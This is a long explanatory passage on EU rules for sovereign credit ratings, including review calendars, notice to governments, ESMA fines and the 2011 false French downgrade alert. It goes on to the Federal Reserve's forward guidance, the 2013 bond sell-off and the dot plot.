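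The EU built its regime in three steps. Regulation 1060/2009 required agencies to register and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and national regulators shared the supervision. Regulation 513/2011 transferred supervision to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU body in Paris. ESMA took over in July 2011, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can inspect agencies, fine them and withdraw their registration, and the agencies pay for its supervision through fees. *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) added the rules on sovereign ratings and a right to sue.

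### Rules aimed at the downgrade loop

At the end of each December, an agency must publish a calendar of the Fridays in the coming year on which it may announce a sovereign rating or an outlook, its view of where the rating is heading. The calendar is meant to make a downgrade less likely to set off a sudden wave of selling. Fox Business' *Focus On France, Portugal in New Credit Ratings Calendar* reported in January 2014, when the first calendars appeared, that agencies had previously published whenever they chose and that euro-area officials accused them of acting at critical moments. An agency that fixes its dates a year ahead can't time a downgrade to coincide with a bond auction. But each agency picks its own dates, so announcements by different agencies can still fall on the same day. In MNI's *Sovereign Rating Review Calendar* for 2026, Fitch and Moody's both have a date for Turkey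 on 23 January.

An agency may set at most three dates a year for an unsolicited rating, meaning one the government did not request. This slows the part of the loop in which higher borrowing costs lead to the next downgrade. The limit does not apply to ratings that governments request, so a government can bring an agency under the limit by ending its contract, if the agency continues to rate it.

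Agencies must also review every sovereign rating at least once every six months. This addresses the problem of ratings that stay too high for too long and then fall several notches at once, which is how Mora explained the Asian downgrades of the 1990s. Together with the limit on dates, the rule gives an agency two or three scheduled chances a year to change an unsolicited rating.

Agencies must publish after European markets close and at least an hour before they reopen. S&P cut Greece to speculative grade on a Tuesday in 2010. Under the new rules, investors would normally have had a weekend to read the report before trading. The delay helps lenders who might otherwise sell for fear that others are selling, and it gives governments and central banks time to respond. It does not help a fund whose own rules require it to sell, because the fund will still sell on Monday. Britain kept the arrangement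 after leaving the EU, and Scope Ratings (2025), a German agency, publishes separate calendars for the two jurisdictions.

The agency must give the government its main reasons and at least a full working day's notice before publishing a rating, so that the government can point out factual errors before any investor sees them. The earlier rule required 12 hours, which could fall overnight. In 2011 the US Treasury had only a few hours to examine S&P's draft.

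Romania used its notice in July 2026. Fitch rated the country BBB-minus, so a cut would have left it with a speculative grade. According to Romania Insider's *Romania avoids downgrade from Fitch after appeal* (2026), Fitch kept the rating only after the government appealed and supplied information that changed the rating committee's original decision. Neither side disclosed the information. The Straits Times' *Political instability to weigh on Romania's deficit reduction efforts beyond 2026* (2026) reported that the budget deficit had narrowed more than expected, so the appeal may have corrected a real error. It may also have been successful lobbying, and outsiders cannot tell which.

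Advance notice also creates a chance for leaks. *The adverse effects of systematic leakage* examined sovereign downgrades from 1988 to 2012 and found unusual falls in countries' share prices before the announcements, with larger falls where institutions were weaker. Prices partly recovered afterwards, which suggests rumours had pushed them too low. The 2013 regulation lengthened the notice, but it treats an unpublished rating as inside information and allows only people the government has named to receive it. The study's data end too early to show whether these restrictions have worked.

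The regulation also bans policy recommendations, to limit the influence ratings have through a government's own spending cuts. An agency may cite a policy as a reason for its rating but may not tell a government what to do. The distinction is thin, because a finance minister can infer a recommendation from the reasons an agency gives. When S&P downgraded France in October 2025, for example, it drew attention to political instability in a week when the prime minister had promised to suspend a pension reform.

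Two further rules concern the spread of panic between countries and the weight investors put on the letter grade. An agency may not announce changes for a group of countries without a separate report on each, although it could still cut nine ratings in one evening by publishing nine reports. Each change must come with a detailed account of the data and the weight of each factor, and a summary of the committee's minutes. Investors can use these to judge whether a downgrade contains new information. In 2026, ESMA's online rulebook still carried the 2013 wording on the calendar and on group announcements, under the heading *Article 8a Sovereign ratings*.

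### Departures from the calendar

An agency that learns something important between two dates would mislead investors by staying silent. The regulation therefore allows it to depart from the calendar when necessary to keep its ratings timely and well founded. ESMA's *Article 8a(4)* (2023), a published answer to agencies' questions, explains that they do not need advance permission but must give detailed reasons. If a government's appeal caused a delay, the agency has to say so. Departures should not become routine, and the agency must still publish outside market hours. It may also let a scheduled date pass without publishing or explaining anything.

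S&P's downgrade of France on 17 October 2025 was such a departure, though S&P still published it on a Friday evening. Reuters' *S&P hands crisis-prone France surprise downgrade* (2025) described the move as rare. It followed a week in which the government faced two votes of no confidence. A surprise downgrade is most likely to do harm during a political crisis, which is also when an agency has most reason to think its old rating is out of date. The exception therefore weakens the calendar in the cases that prompted the calendar.

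The calendar covers the government's own rating, but changing that rating can have wider effects. S&P Global Ratings' *French Government-Related Entities Ratings Lowered To 'A+/A-1' After Similar Action On France* (2025) announced cuts four days later to the ratings of bodies including the French development agency and the Paris public hospitals, because S&P gives them the same rating as the state. Oninvest's *French bond yields rose after an unscheduled downgrade by S&P* noted that some large funds aim for a portfolio average of at least AA, so they might have to sell French bonds even though France remained far above speculative grade.

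In 2026 the agencies again announced their decisions on France one after another. Euronews' *Debt* (2026) reported in October that Moody's had left the country's rating unchanged. In late November S&P cut the outlook to negative, which the economy minister called a "warning", according to Euronews' *France's credit outlook cut to negative by S&P* (2026).

### The false French downgrade of 2011

At 15:57 on 10 November 2011, S&P's website sent about 468 subscribers an email whose header announced a downgrade of France. S&P had not changed the rating. Funds Europe's *S&P mistake triggers French bond panic* (2011) reported that the market reacted before the agency issued a correction.

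ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2014) traces the error to a decision to keep S&P's assessments of national banking systems, which are not credit ratings, in the same database as its ratings. The technical specifications treated the two alike. S&P staff took more than three weeks to notice that the site was showing the wrong banking assessment for France. When they tried to remove it, the system registered a change and sent the alert. The person who had approved the upload had forgotten about it. S&P had no internal department for auditing its computer systems.

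ESMA concluded that S&P had broken two rules on internal controls. The regulation allows a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach, and ESMA decided the evidence established neither, even though its own account describes poor testing, confused staff and nobody clearly in charge. It issued a public notice instead. The Irish Times' *EU watchdog censures S&P for French rating cut error* called the notice the authority's first enforcement action, and noted that the error had strengthened EU lawmakers' case for tougher rules.

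The email is also the nearest thing to an experiment on a large country's rating, because its timing had nothing to do with French finances. But investors were already selling French bonds that week as Italy's crisis deepened, and those who believed the email may have assumed that S&P had learned something new about France. The market's reaction therefore doesn't show the effect of a lower rating alone.

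### Fines and lawsuits

ESMA's later penalties were heavier, but still small for companies of this size. These were the largest between 2011 and 2024:

| Year | Agency | Total fine | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fitch | €1.38 million | Too little notice to a government, and early disclosure of sovereign ratings within its group |
| 2017 | Moody's | €1.24 million | Poor explanation of its ratings of the EU and other international bodies |
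| 2019 | Fitch | €5.13 million | Rating companies linked to a large shareholder |
| 2021 | Moody's | €3.70 million | Conflicts of interest involving shareholders |
| 2023 | S&P | €1.11 million | Publishing ratings before the securities had been announced |
| 2024 | Scope | €2.20 million | Conflicts of interest |

The 2016 fine enforced the older, 12-hour version of the notice rule. ESMA's *Public notice* (2016) describes Fitch supervisors who did not exercise their control functions, and internal checks that failed to detect this. The largest case, according to ESMA's *Public notice* (2019), concerned an individual who indirectly owned 20% of Fitch's parent company until April 2018 and sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated. Investment Executive's *S&P fined by ESMA for rating rule breaches* reported that, in the 2023 case, S&P had also removed ratings from its public platforms without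 explanation.

The six fines add up to less than €15 million, roughly 1% of what S&P alone paid to settle the American mortgage cases, and none was for an inaccurate rating. The law sets the basic amounts, €500,000 to €750,000 for the most serious breaches, and ESMA multiplies them for aggravating factors. ESMA names the agency and describes what it did, details that the SEC's examination reports leave unclear.

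The 2013 regulation also lets investors and rated borrowers claim damages if an agency broke one of the listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affected a rating. France could not have used this provision over the false email even if it had existed in 2011, because the email did not change S&P's rating of France. Investors must also show that they reasonably relied on the rating. Another article forbids banks, insurers and funds from relying solely on ratings, so an institution that relied on one too heavily has a weaker claim.

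A government faces a harder problem, because it must prove how much the rating cost it. Suppose an agency's misconduct lowers a country's rating by one notch and the country then borrows €10 billion. If a notch adds 0.2 percentage points to the yield, as Url estimated for the first month, the extra interest is €20 million a year. If it adds 1.35 points, as Gärtner and colleagues estimated for the crisis, the extra interest is €135 million a year. Economists disagree about which estimate is closer, and a judge would have to choose between them.

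No investor or government is known to have won damages under the article. National law determines what counts as gross negligence and proof of cause, so a claimant can't be sure of the standard in advance. Italian prosecutors instead brought criminal charges against staff of S&P and Fitch, accusing them of manipulating markets through their reports and ratings on Italy during the crisis. A court in Trani acquitted them in 2017.

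### Suspending ratings and creating a public agency

Two bolder ideas did not become law. In the autumn of 2011 Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner for financial services, considered letting ESMA suspend the ratings of countries that were negotiating or receiving a rescue. A country that relies on official loans borrows little from the market, so investors have less need for a new rating, but a downgrade can still trigger forced sales of its existing bonds and may disrupt the rescue talks. Barnier (2011), *Statement By EU Commissioner For Internal Market And Financial Services Michel Barnier*, issued the day after S&P's false email, said that the agencies had a particular responsibility in tense markets. But the proposal the Commission published four days later left out the suspension power.

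The agencies had warned that suspending ratings would frighten investors more than a low grade. A suspension would also show that officials expected trouble, and investors might start selling the bonds of whichever country seemed likely to be next. Funds and contracts that require a minimum rating could treat a suspended rating as no rating, forcing the sales the suspension was meant to prevent. To avoid this, officials would have needed to freeze the last published grade for legal purposes. The ECB had already achieved much the same for Greece by waiving its own minimum rating, without stopping anyone from publishing.

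Supporters of a public European agency hoped that it would avoid the conflict of interest in charging the borrowers it rated, and that it would compete with the three dominant companies. The regulation required the Commission to study the idea, and the Commission reported in 2016 without proposing such an agency. Investors would have had good reason to distrust a body funded by the governments it rated, especially if it rated them more favorably than its rivals did. Roland Berger, a German consulting firm, had tried to start a privately funded European agency but could not find enough investors.

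### Market reactions since the new rules

Evidence that the calendar has calmed markets is thin. Binici, Hutchison and Miao (2020), in *Market Price Effects*, measured how the cost of insuring government debt against default moved around rating announcements. Announcements still had significant effects after the global financial crisis, but generally smaller ones. In European share markets, S&P's negative announcements were the ones that moved prices at home and abroad, mostly before the new regime. Neither comparison isolates the calendar's effect. The calendar started in 2014, after the ECB had promised to preserve the euro, and from 2015 the ECB was buying government bonds on a huge scale.

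A smaller market reaction on the day of a downgrade can also be misleading. Suppose a downgrade would raise a country's yield by 20 basis points, and investors think there is a 70% chance of one on the scheduled Friday. The yield will rise by about 14 points beforehand. If the downgrade comes, the yield will rise by only 6 more, and if it doesn't, the yield will fall by 14. A researcher who measured only the reaction to the downgrade would find that its effect had shrunk by 70%, although the government would pay as much extra interest as it would after an unexpected downgrade.

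Scheduled dates encourage this kind of anticipation. On the day of Fitch's French review in August 2026, Euronews' *Fitch to unveil France's rating* (2026) already described no change as likely. The calendar probably reduces surprise, which is useful to a government selling bonds, but nobody has shown that it reduces the total cost of a downgrade. Comparing scheduled and unscheduled downgrades would not settle the question, because agencies depart from the calendar when the news is unusually bad.

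### Can a regulator correct the methods?

The EU regulates how agencies publish ratings far more closely than how they reach them. ESMA may check that methods are rigorous, systematic and tested against past experience, but it has no power under the regulation to judge whether a method or a rating is appropriate. Lawmakers explained that different methods can give different results, none of which is incorrect.

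Stellinga (2019), in *Why performativity limits credit rating reform*, argues that policymakers were unable to go further, whereas many scholars think they were unwilling. Ratings help create the risks they describe, so regulators have no independent measure of the true risk with which to correct them. In the invented country with the threshold, forecasts of 4% and 100% both come true, so an official could not tell from any record of defaults which method to require.

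Stellinga adds that the obvious reforms could make matters worse. If every agency had to use one standard method, they would all make the same mistakes and downgrade the same countries at the same time. A public agency could have a similar effect, because investors might treat its view as the official one. Replacing ratings in financial rules with market prices might be even more dangerous. If banks needed more capital whenever the yield on a bond they held rose, each sale would raise the yield and give other banks a reason to sell. This pressure would arise every day, whereas scheduled sovereign ratings come out two or three times a year.

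The EU's attempt to remove ratings from its own laws supports this last point. The 2013 regulation aimed to delete every reference to ratings that serves a regulatory purpose by January 2020, provided suitable alternatives existed. EU bank capital rules still use ratings after that deadline. American regulators did remove them, but for the debt of foreign governments they only switched to another forecaster.

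This argument does not apply to all credit ratings, though. The missing benchmark matters only where ratings strongly affect the outcome. American federal borrowing costs barely responded to three downgrades, and the 2010 rescaling changed towns' yields too little to make a sound borrower default. For borrowers like these, later defaults remain a fair but slow test of an agency's method, because defaults are rare. Some failures can be identified without a benchmark. The American cases against S&P and Moody's rested on the companies' claims about their own methods, so nobody had to establish the true risk of any bond.

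The EU did intervene more boldly, to some extent, where the feedback is weaker, as one would expect if inability were the main reason for its caution. Issuers of structured products must hire two agencies, and an agency that rates re-securitisations, which are built out of other securitised debts, generally has to stop rating new ones from the same source after four years. But the regulation justifies this rotation on the grounds that conflicts of interest in that market are severe and agencies there are easy to replace, and it doesn't require rotation elsewhere partly because of the cost. Those reasons would apply even if ratings had no influence on defaults.

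The American insurance regulators are a harder case for Stellinga's argument, because their switch from ratings to loss estimates for mortgage securities stopped the forced sales. Insurers ended up with much less capital, but this was because of how the regulators turned the estimates into capital requirements. The regulators could have demanded more capital for the same estimated loss without first settling the correct rating.

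## The Federal Reserve from 2011 to 2013: a forecast used as a policy tool

A central bank sets the interest rate it forecasts, so it can make the forecast come true, whereas a rating agency can push a government towards default but does not decide whether the government pays. Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about the likely future path of its policy rate. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) relied on this heavily from 2011 to 2013, when it had no room left to cut the rate.

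The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets a target for the Fed's policy rate, the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, recalled in *Monetary Policy since the Onset of the Crisis* (2012) that the committee had lowered the target from 5.25% in August 2007 to nearly zero sixteen months later. Williams (2012), then president of the San Francisco Fed, said in a speech, *The Federal Reserve's Unconventional Policies*, that standard rules of thumb implied a rate well below zero during the recession. But savers can hold cash at zero interest, so they would empty their accounts if banks charged them much to keep money there.

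### Why a central bank at zero talks about future rates

A lender can make one five-year loan or five successive one-year loans, so the five-year rate stays close to the average of the one-year rates lenders expect, plus a premium for risk. Suppose they expect one-year rates of 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% over the next five years, an average of 2%. If the central bank persuades them that it will start raising its rate a year later than they thought, they expect 0%, 0%, 1%, 2% and 3%, an average of 1.2%. A firm that borrows $10 million for five years then pays $80,000 less a year, even though the current policy rate has not changed.

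A rise in expected inflation can add to the effect. If people expect inflation of 1%, a loan at 2% costs the borrower 1% a year after inflation. If the announcement lowers the loan rate to 1.2% and also raises expected inflation to 1.5%, the loan costs minus 0.3% a year after inflation.

Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, turned this into a theory of what a central bank should do when its interest rate is at zero. In their model, spending depends on the whole expected path of short-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation. Creating money to buy assets achieves nothing unless it changes what people expect of future policy. The best available policy is a believable commitment to keep the rate low for some time after the economy has recovered enough to justify raising it. People who expect the boom this would cause spend more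 during the slump.

Once the economy recovers, though, the central bank has nothing left to gain from the promise, and its usual concern about inflation will tempt it to raise the rate sooner than it promised. People who foresee this will not believe the promise.

### Forecasts and promises

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of guidance a central bank might give about future interest rates. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of the bank's likely response to it. Odyssean guidance is a public commitment to a future action that the bank may later regret. It is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

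People can interpret the same announcement either way. If a central bank says its rate will probably stay near zero for three years, one shop owner may conclude that the bank expects three bad years, and cancel a planned expansion. Another may conclude that credit will stay cheap even after customers return, and borrow to expand now. The announcement lowers long-term interest rates in both cases, so bond yields alone can't show how people interpreted it.

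A forecast of the Fed's own interest rate becomes a promise when it commits the Fed to holding the rate at zero for longer than it will later want to. Suppose, as an invented example, that cheap credit speeds up the recovery, so that the Fed will want to raise its rate in month 30 minus a quarter of the number of months at zero it announces. If it announces 12 months, it will want to wait until month 27. If it announces 24, it will want to raise the rate in month 24, so the forecast is stable. If it announces 36, the economy recovers faster and the Fed will want to raise the rate in month 21, so keeping its word means acting against its own judgment for 15 months. Only the 36-month announcement depends on people trusting the Fed's word. If the announcement frightens people instead, the recovery slows, the Fed will want to wait longer, and the gloomy forecast becomes partly self-fulfilling.

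Campbell and colleagues looked for signs of the gloomy reading in data from 1994 to 2007. They used the prices of interest rate futures, contracts that pay out according to a future short-term rate, to measure how much each FOMC statement changed the rate investors expected a year ahead. For each percentage point by which a statement raised expected rates, forecasters cut their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters by 0.16 to 0.19 points, although an unexpected tightening ought to make them predict more unemployment. Campbell and colleagues infer that forecasters took a tightening as a sign that the Fed had good news about the economy. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson offered another explanation in 2023, that the Fed and the forecasters were responding to the same recent public news. The link is weak under either explanation, since FOMC statements explained less than 5% of the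 variation in forecasts.

The effect on borrowing costs was much clearer. Before the crisis, a statement that raised expected rates by one percentage point raised the ten-year Treasury yield by a little under 0.6 points and the yields on long-term company bonds by about a third of a point. From 2007 to 2011 the estimated effects were larger, about 0.9 and 0.6 points. Surprise changes in the current policy rate had no detectable effect on company bonds in either period.

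### "At least through mid-2013"

The Fed had described its near-zero rate as likely to last "for some time" in December 2008 and "for an extended period" from March 2009. On 9 August 2011, four days after S&P downgraded the United States, it gave a date. In the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2011), the committee "currently anticipates" that economic conditions, mainly idle workers and factories and low inflation, will probably justify exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013". It also reported that growth had been considerably slower than it had expected. Seven members voted for the statement, and three voted against it because they wanted to keep "for an extended period".

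The wording was a forecast, but some members also meant it to be a policy tool. According to the minutes quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FOMC Minutes Show Some Dissension at Fed After S&P's U.S. Debt Downgrade* (2011), members who wanted easier policy generally favoured being more explicit about the period the forecast covered.

Reporters interpreted the Fed's announcement that afternoon both as a promise and as a gloomy forecast. Treasury & Risk's *Fed to Keep Record Low Rates* (2011) reported that the Fed had "pledged" to hold its rate down. Associated Press' *Fed to Keep Interest Rate Near Zero for 2 Years* (2011) led with the Fed's "dim outlook" for the economy. The Dow Jones share index fell by more than 176 points, then rebounded and was up more than 265. According to CNNMoney's *Treasury yields slide to record low after Fed* (2011), the ten-year yield fell to 2.03%, matching its record low,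 then rose to 2.25%.

Expectations of the policy rate moved a long way. Crump, Eusepi and Moench (2013), in *Making a Statement*, compared surveys of professional forecasters. Before the meeting, 35 of 45 expected a rate above 0.3% at the end of 2012. Afterwards, only 2 of 46 did. Femia, Friedman and Sack (2013), in *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*, used the New York Fed's survey of primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with it. The dealers had put the chance that the first rise would come in the second half of 2013 or later at 18%. A month later they put it at 78%. The FOMC moved the date back twice in 2012:

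| Announced | Date given | Two-year yield, one day | Ten-year yield, one day | Expected short rate near the date given, one day | Chance of no rise before then, in dealers' next survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2011 | mid-2013 | −7 basis points | −7 | −26 | 78% |
| 25 January 2012 | late 2014 | −1 | −7 | −17 | 37% |
| 13 September 2012 | mid-2015 | −1 | −3 | −6 | 59% |

Investors had partly expected the later changes, so the one-day moves understate their effect. The September statement also announced new purchases of mortgage bonds. Williams gives a larger figure for August 2011, a fall in Treasury yields of 10 to 20 basis points, which he compares with the usual effect of cutting the policy rate by 0.75 to 1 percentage point. The ten-year yield moved by more than 20 basis points within that afternoon, so the estimated effect depends partly on when one measures it.

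Canada provides a cleaner test because it can be compared with the United States. On 21 April 2009 the Bank of Canada announced a "conditional commitment" to hold its rate at 0.25% until the end of June 2010, provided the outlook for inflation allowed it. Woodford (2013), in *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks*, reports that the rate investors expected six to twelve months ahead fell by 10 to 15 basis points that day and stayed down for several weeks, while the equivalent American rate did not fall. In early June a strong US jobs report pushed the expected Canadian rate above its pre-announcement level. Investors were right to take the condition seriously, as the bank withdrew the commitment in April 2010 and raised its rate on 1 June, four weeks before the period ended.

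Neither study establishes whether the American announcement raised spending. Crump and colleagues found that forecasts of 2012 growth slipped after the August meeting, while inflation forecasts hardly changed. That is consistent with forecasters taking the announcement as bad news about the economy, but other bad news arrived in the two weeks between the meeting and the survey. Femia and colleagues examined how low dealers thought unemployment would have to fall, at a given rate of inflation, before the Fed raised interest rates. Over time, dealers expected the Fed to wait for lower unemployment, which suggests that they saw a change of policy and not only a darker outlook. However, the survey did not include this question until September 2011, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison for the first announcement.

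In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used a model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if the Fed had made no promises and had kept as close as it could to its past behavior. They concluded that guidance did harm in the first years after the crisis and began to help in late 2011. Their result depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond to promises, which are disputed.

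The forecast came true, in that the Fed kept its rate near zero through mid-2013 and did not raise it until December 2015. This outcome doesn't show whether the Fed correctly forecast a weak economy, kept a promise, or prolonged the weakness by making an announcement that discouraged spending.

### Thresholds in place of dates

A date has to change whenever the outlook does, and each change leaves the public to guess whether the economy or the policy has shifted. In December 2012 the FOMC replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as three things held:

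- unemployment was above 6.5%;
- the committee projected inflation of no more than 2.5% between one and two years ahead;
- longer-term inflation expectations remained stable.

Charles Evans, the Chicago Fed president who co-wrote the 2012 paper on Delphic and Odyssean guidance, had proposed a similar rule in 2011, with thresholds of 7% for unemployment and 3% for inflation.

The advantage of this conditional forecast is that investors can update it themselves. If unemployment falls faster than expected, they can expect the first rise sooner without a new announcement. The inflation condition limits the damage if a promise of low rates proves too generous. But Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, stressed in February 2013 that these were thresholds, not triggers. Unemployment below 6.5% would allow a rise but not require one, so the statement gave a minimum wait and left the date open.

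Unemployment fell below the threshold in April 2014, after the FOMC had dropped the numbers from its statement. Unemployment was 5% when the committee finally raised the rate.

### The bond sell-off of 2013

The Fed was also buying $85 billion of Treasury and mortgage bonds a month to push long-term rates down. It had tied the purchases to improvement in the job market but set no numerical target. On 22 May 2013 Bernanke told Congress that the committee might slow the purchases in one of its next few meetings. On 19 June he added that the slowdown could start later that year and the purchases could end around the middle of 2014. He stressed that slower purchases would not bring forward the first rate rise, and the thresholds did not change.

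Investors sold bonds anyway. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 1.7% at the start of May to almost 3% in early September, including a rise of about 0.3 points in the three trading days from 19 June. The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage went from under 3.5% to about 4.5%. On 18 September the Fed surprised investors by leaving its purchases unchanged, and the ten-year yield fell by almost 0.2 points in a day. When the Fed announced in December that it would reduce them, the yield barely moved.

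*Monetary Policy Confusion* (2013), an economist's blog post on the June statement, argues that the Fed's guidance on interest rates and its guidance on asset purchases were no longer consistent. Inflation had fallen and the Fed expected it to stay lower. A rational forecaster would therefore expect near-zero rates to last longer under the rate guidance and more buying under the purchase guidance. But the FOMC announced no increase in purchases, and Bernanke was preparing the public for a reduction.

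Williams had said in 2012 that bond purchases strengthen guidance because the central bank is "putting its money where its mouth is". If investors believed the rate forecast partly because of the purchases, a plan to end the purchases would weaken that belief. Some of the rise in yields probably had less to do with rate expectations, since investors who had bought long-term bonds expecting the Fed to keep buying now wanted more interest for holding them. But traders also began to expect the first rate rise sooner, so Bernanke's assurance only partly worked.

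### Steering by market forecasts

During the sell-off, the Fed had to decide how much weight to give the market-implied path, the future policy rates inferred from the prices of interest rate contracts. Traders may know things about the economy that the Fed's staff do not. But the path also reflects traders' guesses about the Fed, including their reactions to what it has told them.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed how this can go wrong, five years before Bernanke joined the Fed. They considered a central bank that raises or lowers its rate in response to private forecasts of inflation. Suppose inflation next year will be 2% plus a shock, minus one point for each point by which the bank tightens policy. Traders know that the shock is one point. The bank sees only their forecast and tightens by k points for each point by which the forecast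 exceeds its 2% target. The traders allow for this response:

| Strength of the response, k | Traders' forecast, and inflation | Tightening (points) | Extra tightening if the bank misreads the forecast by 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 2.1% | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 2.01% | 0.99 | 4.95 |

The more strongly the bank responds to the forecast, the closer inflation comes to the target and the less the bank can learn from the forecast about the shock. If the bank insisted on a forecast of exactly 2%, traders would have to forecast 2% whatever the shock was. The bank would then learn nothing from them and could not choose the tightening that would make 2% correct, so no consistent outcome exists. Bernanke and Woodford also found that rules based on forecasts are prone to the opposite problem, in which several different sets of expectations would each prove correct.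 They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

Guidance adds to the problem because it makes traders' forecasts resemble the bank's. Woodford cites work by Eric Swanson and John Williams, who found that futures on rates several quarters ahead reacted much less to economic news after August 2011. This was a success for the Fed, since investors believed that the rate would stay low whatever the next jobs report contained. But those prices also held less information about how investors judged the economy. The method can't tie the change to a particular day, and investors may have become more pessimistic for reasons other than the guidance.

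Woodford also criticises central banks that base their inflation forecasts on the market-implied path of interest rates, as the Bank of England has done since 2004. A central bank that does not expect to follow that path publishes a forecast it does not believe. He argues that a consistent forecast requires the bank to predict its own policy decisions.

### Households shown the Fed's statements

Bond traders read FOMC statements within seconds, but households do much of the spending that guidance is meant to encourage. Researchers can choose at random who reads a central bank's statement, which they cannot do with credit ratings. *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports an experiment with nearly 20,000 Americans from a panel of households that record their shopping. In the first survey, in May and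 June 2018, participants gave their own inflation forecasts and then received one of eight forms of information about inflation, including the Fed's 2% target, the full FOMC statement and news articles about the latest meeting.

Reading the whole statement changed people's forecasts about as much, on average, as learning the target alone. Coibion and colleagues report that news articles changed them only half as much, although most people would hear of an FOMC meeting through the news. The effect on expectations faded over the following months, but the people whose expectations had changed also changed their spending. Household expectations therefore seem to matter, while the details of a carefully worded statement add little beyond the target itself.

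Households usually expect inflation well above 2%, so learning the target lowers their forecasts. That is a problem for guidance when interest rates are at zero, because Eggertsson and Woodford's remedy depends on people expecting more inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms.

The trial also showed people the information directly, which the Fed cannot do. In August 2020 the Fed announced that it would let inflation run somewhat above 2% after periods below it, a policy close to the one Eggertsson and Woodford had recommended. *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, describes a daily survey of households in which the share who had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly after the announcement and fell back within days. Those who had heard the news were no better than others at identifying the new strategy.

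The sociologist Timo Walter makes a related criticism of central banks in *One future to bind them all* (2023). He argues that they have become very good at controlling what financial markets expect, and have mistaken this for control over what happens. Central banks still depend on markets to influence the people who set prices and spend money. He points to the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the inflation that began in 2021, both of which central banks failed to contain despite their influence on markets.

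### Why distant promises do less than theory predicts

Standard models predict that guidance should be extremely powerful. Let c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on be the number of points by which the interest rate after inflation is below normal in this quarter, the next and so on. Let y be the percentage by which spending is above normal, and π the rise in inflation. Leaving out a small discount on the future, the usual equations reduce to

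y₀ = σ(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …)

π₀ = κ(y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + …)

where σ measures how strongly spending reacts to interest rates and κ how strongly prices react to spending. Since every c has the same weight, a one-point cut five years from now raises spending today by as much as a cut now. It also raises spending in every quarter until then, so firms raise their prices in anticipation. A cut today raises inflation by κσ. A promise of the same cut in 20 quarters raises today's inflation by 21κσ.

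The full effect is larger still. If the central bank holds its rate at zero in the meantime, higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper, which raises spending and inflation again. Woodford explains that small changes in beliefs about later conditions therefore produce large changes now.

Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson named the mismatch between these predictions and experience in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*. Economists have proposed several explanations. Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson argued in 2016 that many households cannot borrow freely and keep savings in case they lose their jobs, so a low rate in five years does little to raise their spending now. Xavier Gabaix suggested in 2020 that people pay less attention to events further away. George-Marios Angeletos and Chen Lian showed in 2018 that a promise has less effect if people doubt that others have heard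 it. A firm will raise its prices in advance only if it expects customers to spend more and competitors to raise theirs. The lenders in the rating example also had to guess what the others would do.

It is also possible that the models are right about promises but the Fed never made one. The FOMC wrote that it "anticipates" low rates, and Del Negro and colleagues note that such an announcement can reveal bad news as well as add stimulus. If the two effects partly cancelled out, the total would be small even if a real promise would have had a large effect. The 2011 surveys lend this some support. Most dealers believed that the rate would stay near zero, so disbelief can't explain why growth forecasts failed to rise. They may have believed it only because they thought the economy would be weak enough to require it.

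## The Federal Reserve's dot plot, 2012 to 2026

On 25 January 2012, the day the FOMC extended its guidance on low rates to late 2014, the Fed published a chart of where each policymaker thought the policy rate should be at the end of the next few years. Investors call it the dot plot, and a new one comes out four times a year with the officials' projections for growth, unemployment and inflation. The committee votes on its statement, but the chart only collects individual opinions, so it can move markets without committing the Fed to anything.

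### What a dot assumes

Nineteen officials can submit dots: the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Only twelve vote on interest rates at a time. The chart carries no names, so readers can't tell which dots belong to voters. Investors focus on the median, or middle dot. If the number of dots is even, the median is the average of the middle two.

Each official assumes that the Fed will follow the policy he or she considers appropriate, as the St. Louis Fed's FRED page *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate, Median* explains. A dot is therefore a conditional forecast, but the reader can't see the condition. Suppose two officials put their dots at 4%. One expects inflation of 3% and thinks 4% is enough to bring it down. The other expects inflation of 2.2% and would want a rate of 5% if inflation reached 3%. If it does,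 only the second official will change position, even though their dots were identical. Fed officials concede this flaw, according to Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*. The Bank of England has responded to the same problem by publishing scenarios.

A dot also marks the outcome an official thinks most likely, even if its probability is below 50%. An official who sees a 40% chance of one rate rise, a 30% chance of none and a 30% chance of three will submit a dot showing one rise, despite seeing a 60% chance that it will be wrong.

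### How far a surprise moves the market

Investors guess most of the dot plot's contents in advance, so its effect on them is hard to see in the raw data. In *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?*, D'Amico, King and Torralba (2026) isolated the part investors had not guessed. Their data cover the 43 charts from September 2015 to June 2026. All three work for the Fed, at its Chicago and New York banks.

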